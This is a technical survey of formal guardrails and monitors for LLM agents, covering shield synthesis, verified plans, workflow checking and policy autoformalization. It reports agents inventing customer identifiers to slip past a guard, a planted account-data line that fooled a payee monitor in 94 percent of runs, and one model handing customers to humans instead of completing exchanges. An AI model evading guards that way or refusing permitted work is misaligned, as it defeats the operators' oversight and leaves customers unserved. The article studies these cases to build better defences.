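A guardrail that checks only the next tool call can let an agent reach a state from which no permitted call leads to completing the task, even though every earlier call obeyed the rules. Developers can prevent this by checking several steps ahead, preferably before the agent makes its first call.

### Permitted steps into a dead end

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the assistant must send a confirmation email within two steps of a refund, where a step is either a pause or a call that runs. The shop also enforces R3 with the allow-list. Customer 17 has passed the identity check and is far below the refund cap, but nobody has approved this customer's address. The assistant proposes a refund of 40 euros, which no rule forbids, and the gate allows it. The allow-list then blocks the confirmation. The assistant can use one step to ask an employee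 to approve the address, but if the employee refuses, the assistant will miss the deadline whatever it does next.

A check that some compliant continuation exists, like the one in Agent-C, would have allowed the refund, because the employee might agree and the email might go out in time. But the assistant doesn't control the employee's answer.

In other dead ends, the agent can still obey the rules but can no longer do the job. Suppose the shop allows only one change per order, and a customer wants both a new delivery address and a different kettle. If the assistant changes the address first, the gate has to block the kettle swap, even though a single call with both changes would have complied.

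### Computing the safe states backwards

Shield synthesis deals with the first kind of dead end. A shield is a gate that a program constructs from the rules and a model of how the system can behave. Like MENTOR, the program treats the situation as a game between the agent and its environment, here the employee. It starts with every state in which no rule has been broken and repeatedly removes the states that the agent cannot safely leave:

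W₀ = all states in which no rule has been broken

Wₙ₊₁ = all states in Wₙ where some action leads to a state in Wₙ, whatever the response

For the refund, the computation goes as follows:

| State | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation due in one step, address not approved | Round 1 | The allow-list blocks the only call that would help |
| Confirmation due in two steps, address not approved | Round 2 | The employee may refuse, which leaves one step |
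| Confirmation due, address approved | Never | The assistant can send the email |
| No confirmation due | Never | The assistant can postpone the refund |

The third round removes nothing, so the computation ends. It always ends when there are finitely many states, because every round before the last removes at least one state. From each remaining state, the agent can reach another remaining state whatever the environment does, so it can obey the rules forever.

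The shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a remaining state. It blocks the refund until an employee has approved the address. If the confirmation must go out in the next step and the assistant proposes something else, the shield has to send a standard email itself.

This shield doesn't guarantee that the customer gets the money, because an assistant that pauses forever also obeys the rules. To guarantee completion, the program also has to work backwards from the finished task, as MENTOR does for its open duties. If the employee can refuse every time, no strategy guarantees the refund, and the computation will show this before the assistant starts.

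### A shield for a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies shield synthesis to a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. An LLM translates each command into a bitvector, a fixed-length string of bits. Seventeen bits describe the action, including the gait, the speed on a scale from 0 to 15, and whether the robot jumps. Another 20 bits describe conditions such as the terrain, the slope and the battery level.

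The rules combine temporal logic with arithmetic on these fields. One example is:

□ ( terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3 )

Other rules forbid galloping on steep slopes or require the robot to slow down after moving fast. Because the bitvectors have fixed lengths, the game is finite, so an algorithm can always decide whether a shield exists. But in the worst case, the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the temporal formula.

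In this game, the environment moves first. For every sensor reading x, there must be an action y that satisfies the rules, written R(x, y). The synthesis program produces a function h that supplies such an action:

∀x R(x, h(x))

If the LLM proposes speed 9 on slippery ground, the function h might return the same action with speed 3. The full shield is a finite-state machine whose states record the parts of the past that the rules depend on. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. Synthesis uses Z3 and runs before the robot starts. While the robot walks, the shield only consults a table and, when necessary, computes a replacement.

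Rodríguez and Sánchez chose not to synthesise the whole controller, because a finite model can't represent terrain and leg contact accurately enough to plan good movements. Instead, the LLM plans the walk, and the shield only has to keep it within the rules.

The experiments covered 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps with each of four robot types. Without the shield, there were 495 violations when a human gave the commands and 560 when an LLM planned them. With the shield, there were none. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, well within the 20 milliseconds available. In a separate test with odd commands, such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", the shield also prevented all violations, but the robot's average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08.

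A second LLM explained each correction to the planner. In longer runs, these explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59 percent, but the planner still needed the shield.

The zeros show that the shield enforces its rules under the conditions it was built for. One example assumption is that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator uses exactly this limit. The limit would not hold for a real robot that steps off a kerb. Rodríguez and Sánchez are still working on a physical robot.

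The shop's database has thousands of customers and orders, so it is harder to model than the robot's 37 bits. A developer can reduce the problem by checking only the plan for the current task.

### Checking a whole plan before the first call

*Soteria* has an LLM write such a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges carry tool calls. A condition on an edge, called a guard, determines when the agent may take it. For the kettle, the plan might be:

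```
START:    total = refunds_today(17)       -> CHECK
CHECK:    if total <= 160                 -> PAY
          else                            -> REFUSE
PAY:      refund(17, 40)                  -> CONFIRM
CONFIRM:  send_email(address, receipt)    -> DONE
```

Each tool has a contract made up of a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the result will satisfy. Here, the precondition for `send_email` is that the address is approved, and the postcondition for `refunds_today` is that the total is between 0 and 200.

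For each stage s, the verifier computes a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. At PAY, for example, the formula includes 0 ≤ total ≤ 160. *Soteria* then uses Dafny, which calls Z3, to check the plan in three ways.

It first checks that each call meets its tool's precondition P under the edge's guard g:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P

The kettle plan fails verification at CONFIRM because nothing in Σ guarantees that the address is approved. The LLM receives the error and can repair the plan by looking up the approval before PAY and refusing the refund if there is no approval. The assistant avoids the dead end before spending any money.

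The next check is for progress. Every stage must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

If the LLM had written `total < 160` and `total > 160`, the plan would get stuck at exactly 160.

For policy rules such as R1, the verifier builds a log of the calls each path would make and tests the rules against it at the end of the plan. It also tracks where values come from, so a rule can require the refund amount to come from the order record. These checks cover every result that the contracts allow, including results that no test has produced.

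The plan may branch but not loop back to an earlier stage. Common procedures, such as refunds, can become sub-plans. The verifier checks each sub-plan once and then treats it as a tool with its own contract. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If a plan still fails after eight retries, the system uses the version that passed the most checks and warns the agent about the checks it failed.

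During the run, the agent receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. In guided mode, the agent may choose calls outside the plan, and a monitor checks each one against the contracts and the rules. Strict mode permits only the calls in the plan, so the assistant could not look up a second order that the customer mentions halfway through. Guided mode therefore suits conversations better.

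### How much the verified plans helped

The experiments covered 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures with files, documents and a terminal. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, first with the best of four alternatives (no guard, AgentSpec and two other guardrails) and then with *Soteria*:

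| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 39 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 47 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

The monitor recorded no violations with any model. As with Agent-C, some of the improvement comes from counting only completions that obey the rules. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30 percent of the tasks unguarded, compared with 19 percent with *Soteria*, but most of the unguarded completions broke a rule. One such rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and breaking that rule may do no harm.

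In retail, the gain for Opus is larger. Without a guard, it completed only 54 percent of the tasks, even when violations are ignored. It often gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The plan specified which call to make.

Adding the components one at a time on the airline tasks gives a clearer idea of what each contributes:

| Set-up | GPT-5.4 mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
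|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the monitor | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verification alone changed little, because the agent could depart from a correct plan. Most of the measured gain came with the runtime monitor. Verification may still matter, since the monitor might have left more agents stuck if they had no good plan to return to, but the experiment doesn't test the monitor without a plan.

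The comparison in the first table also uses only one attempt per task. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning retries, *Soteria* averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. *Soteria*'s advantage over an ordinary monitor is therefore uncertain for that model.

On airline tasks, *Soteria* writes a new plan after each customer message, which raised the average cost per task with GPT-5.4 mini from 3 to 12.5 cents. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost with Opus fell from 97 to 43 cents, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

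### Verifying the policy instead of the plan

Unlike a plan, which is valid for one task, a policy program can check any action the agent proposes. Dantas and colleagues describe VeriGuard, a 2025 system from Google that generates such a program and proves it correct before deployment. The system first clarifies what the user wants and turns this into a safety specification. It then writes the policy program, tests it, tries to verify it formally, and revises it until it passes. During the run, the finished program checks each of the agent's actions, so the computationally intensive proof doesn't have to be repeated.

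For the shop, the program could be a gate that enforces the refund cap. If the specification omits the confirmation deadline, the proof will still succeed, but the program will allow the refund to customer 17 and leave the assistant in the dead end.

Dantas and colleagues consider VeriGuard the closest of the systems they surveyed to offering a guarantee that covers whole runs while letting the agent plan as it goes. They add that the policy must be finite and fixed in advance.

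### Checking the workflow graph

Some developers set the order of an agent's steps themselves, instead of leaving it to the model, by defining a workflow graph in a framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI. Each node in the graph is a model call, a tool call, a human approval or a choice between branches. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts this graph from the developer's code and checks it without running the agent.

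In one example, an assistant sorts incoming mail. The developer added a step that drafts replies to normal messages but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent messages still get replies, so a test with urgent messages won't reveal the fault. Agentproof finds the dead end by searching for nodes with no way out, and prints the path that leads there. It also searches backwards from the exits to find loops that the agent can enter but never leave.

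To check for missing human approvals, Agentproof deletes all approval nodes from the workflow graph and searches from the start node. If the search still reaches the refund tool, some path to that tool skips approval. The search takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges.

Agentproof checks rules about order by turning each one into an automaton and exploring pairs of graph node and automaton state. A 12-node graph and a two-state automaton form only 24 pairs, so the search covers every path, including those that repeat a loop any number of times.

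However, rules in this language are easy to misread. The rule "a refund leads to a confirmation" requires the confirmation only before the next refund, so a workflow that issues one refund and ends without a confirmation email doesn't break it. One sample policy, labelled "deploy approval", has the same form, with deployment first and approval second, so it doesn't prevent an unapproved deployment. The search for paths without human approval would be the right check for that.

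Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows to test the tool and deliberately included typical mistakes. Five had structural faults, including two dead ends and one with an exit the agent could never reach. Ten included no human approval, although some were low-risk tasks that may not need it. The figures therefore indicate what the tool can detect, but they don't measure how common such faults are in practice.

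The structural checks took 4 milliseconds on a graph with 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds on one with 5,000. They took 26 times as long on a graph five times as large because the code for two of the checks scans the edges inefficiently. This inefficiency hardly matters for the test workflows, which had between 5 and 12 nodes.

The graph contains tool names but not customer numbers, so the static check can't detect when an agent checks Anna's identity and then looks up Ben. The check treats every branch as possible, so it may report a path that the conditions rule out. In LangGraph, it recognises human approval by the word "human" in a node's name, so it can overlook an approval node called "manager review". If the workflow consists of one model node that may call any tool, the graph contains almost nothing to check.

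### When a tool breaks its contract

All these proofs depend on a model of something outside the agent. The robot's shield relies on the robot's sensors and on limits to how fast the ground can change. Agentproof relies on the framework to follow the extracted graph, but some frameworks let a program add agents or change transitions during the run. If that happens, the developer has to check the graph again.

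For plans, the critical assumption is that tools behave as their contracts specify. *Soteria* checks this during the run by comparing each result with the contract's postcondition, and aborts if they disagree. The tool has already acted by then, so aborting only prevents further steps based on a false assumption. For example, if a refund tool's contract specifies a paid refund but the tool returns "pending", somebody still has to find out whether the customer got the money.

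A false result can also satisfy the contract. If `refunds_today` reads an old copy of the database and returns 120 when the true total is 180, the result still lies between 0 and 200, as the contract requires. The plan then pays 40 euros and breaks the cap, although the plan, the proof and the monitor all worked correctly. The same happens if a second assistant pays the customer a refund between the lookup and the payment. The shop can prevent both errors by having the payment system check the cap at the moment it pays.

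The runtime monitor also has to handle agents that depart from the plan and plans that passed only some of the checks. It can't repair every departure. In guided mode, for example, the agent can still pay a refund and stop without sending the confirmation, and *Soteria*, like Agent-C, detects this only at the end of the task.

### From a blocked call to a new plan

Dantas and colleagues found that most enforcement systems respond to a violation by blocking the action, logging it or aborting the run. The one partial exception in their survey was Agent-C, which has the model write a different call. No system they surveyed produced a new sequence of steps that provably satisfied the rules and still led to the goal.

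Dantas and colleagues consider this gap important because of one experiment on τ-bench with two open-weight models. Guards blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the check, and the guard blocked those attempts too. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. They give the evidence their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study. The models were also weak and might have failed many of the tasks without the guards. In the *LEANGUARD* experiment, by contrast, bare refusals reduced task success by less than 4 percentage points.

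Dantas and colleagues offer the untested hypothesis that this may be because models rarely encounter refusals in training. A refusal puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes, which lead to even less familiar situations. According to imitation learning theory, the number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the number of steps. A verified new plan might interrupt this process by giving the agent a next step.

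*Soteria* closes part of the gap. After a blocked call, the agent can take an alternative branch of its plan that the verifier has already checked. If no branch fits, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning, with the monitor still checking each call. In a conversation, the planner writes and verifies a new plan after the customer's next message, but not after a blocked call alone. *LEANGUARD*'s search for repairs changes only a single call. Neither system responds to a violation by making a new, verified plan, so the survey's finding still holds on that point.

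Recovery is harder when the system is already in a forbidden state. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an LLM that controls a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. A gate that accepts an action only if it ends every overload will block all progress if recovery takes several steps. In 21 test runs of this kind, the grid never recovered under such a gate.

SiLR tries each action in a copy of the simulator first and accepts it only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5 percent. A gate that accepts any action that lowers the total overload can make one line much worse. For example, if two lines are overloaded by 10 units each, an action that changes this to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1. The grid recovered in all 21 runs with SiLR, compared with 9 for the best gate based on the total. On a wider set of 24 scenarios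 with five runs each, the difference was proportionally smaller, with 120 recoveries against 96.

SiLR's gate only selects among actions the LLM proposes, so SiLR doesn't write a plan itself. Its small tolerances can also add up, and an overload could grow by almost half over eight steps. SiLR will also block a brief overload of another line, even if that is the only way out of an emergency.

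## How much of a written policy can be put into logic

Shields, verified plans and gates all need rules in a formal language, but most organisations write their policies in ordinary language. Somebody has to translate the shop's policy into formulas before the shop can use any of these tools, and some sentences may have no formal equivalent.

### Policies too vague to check

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents to find out which rules they set. Their study, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, first appeared in April 2026 under a different title. It sorts the benchmarks as follows:

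| Rules in the benchmark | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Goals with undefined terms | 19 |
| Checkable rules for the agent as a whole | 5 |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

The 49 benchmarks without rules, or 61 percent, rely on common sense. AgentHarm, for example, requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport but doesn't instruct it to put safety before the user's request. The 19 benchmarks with goals use sentences such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" without defining "unsafe".

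Designers also disagree about what common sense requires. In one benchmark, an agent must always ask before sharing private information, while in another it may share the information if the social context is suitable. CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for sales agents, is even internally inconsistent. It has two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead counts as qualified, but the expected response is a refusal on privacy grounds for one and an ordinary answer for the other, so no single rule fits both.

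All five benchmarks with checkable rules for the whole agent cover narrow jobs, such as customer service. A narrow job, like the shop's, needs few tools, so somebody can list the rules in advance. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow jobs have no such list.

### Counting the rules that software can enforce

The study's main result is that software can enforce 74 percent of the requirements with fixed checks. This figure comes from policies for three of the 80 benchmarks. For τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars, the researchers counted each sentence of the policy as a candidate requirement. The third benchmark, MedAgentBench, tests assistants for electronic medical records and has no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules. An automated hazard analysis suggested 5,138 more, which the researchers sampled, merged and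 split until 38 remained.

They then removed sentences that only state a fact, such as that a user's profile contains an email address. They also removed requirements that the agent's behaviour cannot fulfil and, in the medical policy, rules that the models had invented for tools that don't exist. For each remaining requirement, they judged by hand whether any of six kinds of check could enforce it:

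| Policy | Candidates | Requirements in scope | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The overall share depends on which policies are included. Without the medical policy that the language models wrote, it would be 86 percent. The count also weights every requirement equally, so a rule about tone counts as much as a rule about refunds.

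Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Most of these checks compare a call's arguments with the database, for instance to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five requirements, all in the medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control. A shop with a similar policy could enforce most of its rules with ordinary code and use the more elaborate methods only for rules like R1.

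The other 33 requirements concern the agent's tone, invented information, common-sense judgments or the order of a conversation. For example, an airline assistant should ask for the customer's details before it asks about the trip. Both questions occur in the conversation, so a gate that checks only tool calls cannot check their order. A developer could enforce the order by dividing the work between two agents and starting the second only when the first has the customer's details.

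The researchers call 74 percent a conservative lower bound, since other kinds of check may exist. But "enforceable" sometimes means only that a check is possible in principle. Of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, the researchers implemented 23, and the benchmark already contained one. The other ten require medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the correct dosage units for each drug. An expert would have to list those units before a formula could check them.

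### Fewer violations without fewer completed tasks

The researchers then ran agents with and without these checks. In both cases, the agent had the full policy in its prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
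| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

With the checks on, no run contained a violation, but this follows from the design, because the same checks block the calls and define the violations. CAR-bench's own policy score, which partly relies on a language model as judge, is better evidence. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The violation rates without checks may be somewhat too high, because some checks need an argument that the original tool doesn't have, such as the customer's number. If the agent couldn't supply it when asked, the run counted as a violation.

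Task completion rose in all four rows, but the increase is statistically significant only for CAR-bench and MedAgentBench. The MedAgentBench result also depends on which unchecked agent is used for comparison. One that wrote its own web requests, instead of using the eight ready-made tools in the table, completed 64 percent of the tasks, which is not significantly below 67 percent.

The researchers attribute the gains to the error messages, which identify the rule a refused call broke, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. Agents gated by *LEANGUARD* also received feedback but completed slightly fewer tasks than they did without a gate, so feedback does not always help. In the airline and medical tests, the guarded tools also required extra arguments, and having to supply them may have made the agents more careful.

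### From a sentence to a formula

The Carnegie Mellon researchers wrote their checks by hand. An organisation with hundreds of rules may want a language model to do the translation, which is called autoformalization. Winston and colleagues used such a translation with human guidance, and MENTOR's developers don't claim that their translated rules capture the manual correctly. A careful version of the process has five steps:

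1. A language model drafts a formula from the policy and the descriptions of the tools.
2. A parser checks the syntax and confirms that every tool and field in the formula exists.
3. A solver looks for rules that contradict each other and for vacuous rules, which can never block anything.
4. A program runs the formula on example calls for which somebody has written down the right verdict.
5. A person compares the formula with the original text.

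If a draft fails a step, the model receives the error and tries again.

Suppose the model misreads R2 as the shop's programmer did earlier, and caps each refund instead of the day's total:

refund(c, v) → v ≤ 200

The formula's syntax is valid and the fields it uses exist. A refund of 40 euros satisfies the formula, so it isn't contradictory, and a refund of 300 euros violates it, so it isn't vacuous. If the tests consist of those two refunds, the formula passes. Only a test with several refunds on one day, such as two of 150 euros, would reveal the mistake. A reviewer who sees "refund" and "200" may also approve the formula.

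A solver can find a counterexample to a draft rule only if it is also given the correct rule. The translation is meant to produce that correct rule, so normally there is nothing to compare the draft with.

The shop could ask for two independent drafts and have the solver compare them. If one draft limits single refunds and the other limits the daily total, the solver will return a refund that only one of them allows. The shop can then ask its manager, "May a customer who has had 180 euros today get another 40?" The manager can answer without reading any logic. But if both drafts limit single refunds, the solver will find no difference.

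### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

How often a valid formula is wrong depends on the model and the text. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with open-weight models small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The tool retrieves similar sentences, along with their formulas, and adds them to the prompt. While the model writes, a grammar blocks symbols that would make the formula invalid. A parser returns any remaining errors to the model, and a separate program checks the finished formulas for conflicts with each other.

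The main test had 70 sentences with known formulas in linear temporal logic. The table compares each model alone with the same model helped by examples, grammar and parser:

| Model | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 96% → 97% | 69% → 79% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 51% → 93% | 31% → 64% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 10% → 79% | 7% → 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 4 billion | 47% → 91% | 24% → 64% |

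The grammar, parser feedback and retrieved examples made most formulas valid, but many still had the wrong meaning. Even with the best model, nearly one formula in five was valid but wrong. Most of the improvement in meaning came from the retrieved examples. With only the grammar and parser feedback, 86 percent of Mistral Nemo's formulas were valid, but only 29 percent were correct.

A second test used 36 difficult sentences from earlier research. Qwen2.5 translated 75 percent of them as the expert had intended, but 15 of the sentences had the same structure as a stored example. When Andresel and colleagues removed the overlapping examples, accuracy fell to 50 percent, or 64 percent if other plausible readings counted as correct. A shop can expect better results if its rules resemble the stored examples.

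Some of the errors come from ambiguous sentences. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can mean that c must follow when at least one of the two conditions fails, or only when both fail. The model's reading depended on the stored examples. If the shop writes "when the order and the address are not verified, ask an employee", it is similarly unclear whether an unverified address alone requires asking an employee. The policy's author should settle the meaning before anyone writes a formula.

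Checking for conflicts helps but can miss some. Andresel and colleagues gave the tool three sentences: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver correctly found the three formulas contradictory. Without the third sentence, it would find no contradiction, because the first two are both true if nobody makes a request.

Rewording the second sentence changed the result. For "no request shall be granted", the tool wrote a formula that forbids requests altogether. The solver still reported a conflict, but it was now between that wrong formula and the third sentence. For "requests are never granted", the tool translated every sentence correctly and then joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". Only one of the formulas then has to hold, so the solver can no longer detect the conflict.

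These sentences are general requirements, not policies for agents, and many are simpler than a company's refund rules. The error rates therefore show what can go wrong, but they don't predict how many of the shop's rules a current commercial model would mistranslate.

### Comparing two independent translations

*MANTRA* uses two translations to generate test cases for agents. It selects part of a manual and has GPT-5.4 write a task with concrete facts, such as a certain monitor being in stock. GPT-5.4 then writes a list of checks for this task, such as "the agent must not create a purchase order", and separately writes a model of the procedure that gives the conditions that must hold before each tool is called and the effects of the call.

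Z3 compares the checks with the model for traces of up to 16 calls. It first searches for a trace that passes all the checks but violates a condition in the model. Such a trace may mean that a check is missing or that the model is too strict. Then, for each check, Z3 searches for a trace that the model permits and only that check rejects, which may mean that the check is too strict. A language model decides whether to repair the checks or the model. After at most five rounds, a person can review the remaining cases.

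Of 703 generated cases, 297 passed both searches without human review. The researchers inspected these, removed 12 with defects such as a check that demanded an exact string, and kept 285, or 41 percent of the total. The share kept ranged from 26 percent for a 16,600-word manual on cabin safety to 71 percent for the short airline policy from τ²-Bench. Length doesn't explain all of the variation, because they kept only 38 percent of the cases from the shortest manual.

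The researchers found no case of the same mistake in both translations, which is encouraging, but they report no accuracy figure against an independent reference. The same language model also produced both translations, so it could mistranslate a sentence the same way twice. The researchers therefore don't claim to certify compliance with the original manual.

Discarding 59 percent of the cases is acceptable for a benchmark, which only needs good test cases. The shop still needs R2 when two translations of it disagree, so it has to resolve each disagreement or enforce the rule in some other way.

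### Blocking 99 of 99

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), who work for the company Sondera, translated the 88-rule medical policy that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had generated. They used Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for rules about who may do what. Their program derives the permitted names and data types from the tool descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules. Cedar's own tools check for invalid syntax, conflicts and vacuous rules, while a smaller Gemini model judges whether the draft matches the policy's text.

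Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further rules from the hand-written checks, since some of these aren't in the policy's text. They then replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. Added up over three versions of the tools, the results for runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record are:

| Recorded runs with an attempted change | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Users who try to make the agent break the policy | 99 of 99 |
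| Ordinary tasks | 253 of 259 |

A gate that refused every change would also have blocked 99 of 99 runs. The translated rules seem to come close to refusing every change, because they blocked 98 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to do an ordinary job (second row). Each of the 99 runs contains an attempted change, but nobody separately established that each change was unsafe.

The rate on ordinary tasks may be high because the agents really broke the policy, or because the translation is stricter than the text. If the agents broke it, they most often did so by changing a record before the user had confirmed the change. The rule that requires this confirmation blocked 416 calls. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to wider coverage of the policy, but don't check the blocked runs against an independent reading of it. They say they measured coverage, not usefulness.

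Their published rules show how a formula can depart from the text:

| Text of the policy | Translated rule |
|---|---|
| Retrieve only what's needed | Block requests for more than 50 entries |
| On a duplicate entry, ask whether a new one is intended | Block every duplicate |
| Confirm that the allergies have been reviewed | Look for words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none" in the user's messages |

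The first rule caps the agent at 50 entries regardless of need, which allows unnecessary fetches and blocks a doctor who needs 51. The second rule is stricter than the written policy because it gives the user no way to confirm the duplicate. The third rule uses a list of words to approximate a semantic predicate, so "I haven't reviewed the allergies yet" might count as a confirmation because it contains the right words.

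Cedar has no memory of earlier calls, so a separate program reads the conversation and sets flags for the Cedar rules to use, such as whether the user has confirmed a change. Cedar's tools can find mistakes in the rules, but not in that program. The translation also leaves out four of the policy's eight sections because their rules depend on how the agent words its answers.

### Can an agent state its intentions without loss?

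Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, make a stronger claim. According to their abstract, their framework forces agents to "losslessly formalize their intentions" as logical constraints before they act. In the framework, the agent has to submit each action as a form with fixed fields. A program with a fixed dictionary turns the fields into a formula, and Z3 checks whether this formula is consistent with the current state and the safety rules:

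state ∧ action ∧ rules

If Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, the action runs. Otherwise, the framework blocks it.

The form can be translated into a formula without losing information. If the form contains the customer number 17 and the amount 40, the formula can contain the same two values. But the claim is about intentions, and information is lost earlier, when the agent fills in the form. A refund form doesn't record whether the kettle is really broken, or whether the agent is serving the customer or obeying an instruction planted in a message.

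Wu and colleagues describe translating language into logic as a challenging open topic, and their prototype does it with prompts and a parser. Their proof relies on the assumption that this translation is faithful, which they call "Structured Intent Fidelity", so the paper assumes what its abstract claims. They also describe their model of the system's state as "deliberately lossy" because it contains only the attributes that matter for the rules.

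A gate can enforce R2 without knowing the agent's intentions if it has the actual amount, the actual total and control over the payment. Wu and colleagues' design partly follows this principle, because the program takes the values from the proposed action and ignores any proof the agent offers. The proof uses the assumption mainly to ensure that the executed action has exactly the effects the formula describes. Other guardrails need this assumption too, and developers can test it for each tool.

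The framework also allows an action whenever the rules can be satisfied. This is unsafe when a value such as the day's total is missing, because Z3 can fill in any value that fits the rules. The proof therefore holds only if the state and the form together determine the outcome.

Wu and colleagues reported no successful attacks, no false alarms, and an average time of 0.44 milliseconds for the logical check. Their experiments covered money transfers and an attempt to remove data from a company network. They describe these experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical measurement of security.

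### Good formulas on incomplete records

Even a correct formula can be checked only against records that contain the facts it refers to. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by applying five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC. The rules require prior approval for destructive actions, switching off protection, payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. They are written in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular people and objects and to elapsed time. An existing monitor, MonPoly, evaluated them on STAC.

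On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 percent). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent, with an uncertainty range of 22 to 38 percent). On STAC, which contains only attacks, they flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8 percent). Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 chains. The software therefore evaluated the formulas correctly, and the false alarms have another cause.

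None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so a rule that allows a payment only after an approval flags every payment. Flagging every call to a tool on a list of risky tools would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, where ordinary customers also pay bills, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could select runs for human review but shouldn't block calls.

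Better logging alone wouldn't solve this problem. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user can't approve anything. STAC has several user messages per chain, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. By contrast, τ-bench's policy requires confirmations, and 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain an explicit approval before a change to the database. These runs contain no labelled attacks, however, so they can't be used to measure detection.

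The records also omit times, the system's state before and after a call, and whether an action can be reversed. To test rules with deadlines, Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs. In one, an export 12 hours after the user's consent meets a 24-hour limit, and the same export after 48 hours violates it. This shows that the logic can express such a rule, but gives little evidence of how well it would work in practice. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, an approval number and the source of each value.

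### Where the records contain enough

For payments, the AgentDojo records include the customer's earlier transactions. Kekatos and colleagues used them to write a more specific rule:

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )

The new rule permits a transfer only if the recipient has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. An attacker's account number usually appears only in the text of a message, so the rule still blocks most transfers to attackers. Compared with the general payment rule alone, false alarms in the banking tasks fell from 44 to 24 percent, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o, but across 700 such runs with various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

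An attacker can exploit this rule by planting a line that looks like an entry in the account data. In a test on 403 flagged runs, one such line caused the monitor to accept the attacker's account in 94 percent. The formula was correct, but the program that identified known payees accepted any text with the right layout. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the program to accept only values returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, the planted line didn't work in any run, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the account database could still get past the monitor.

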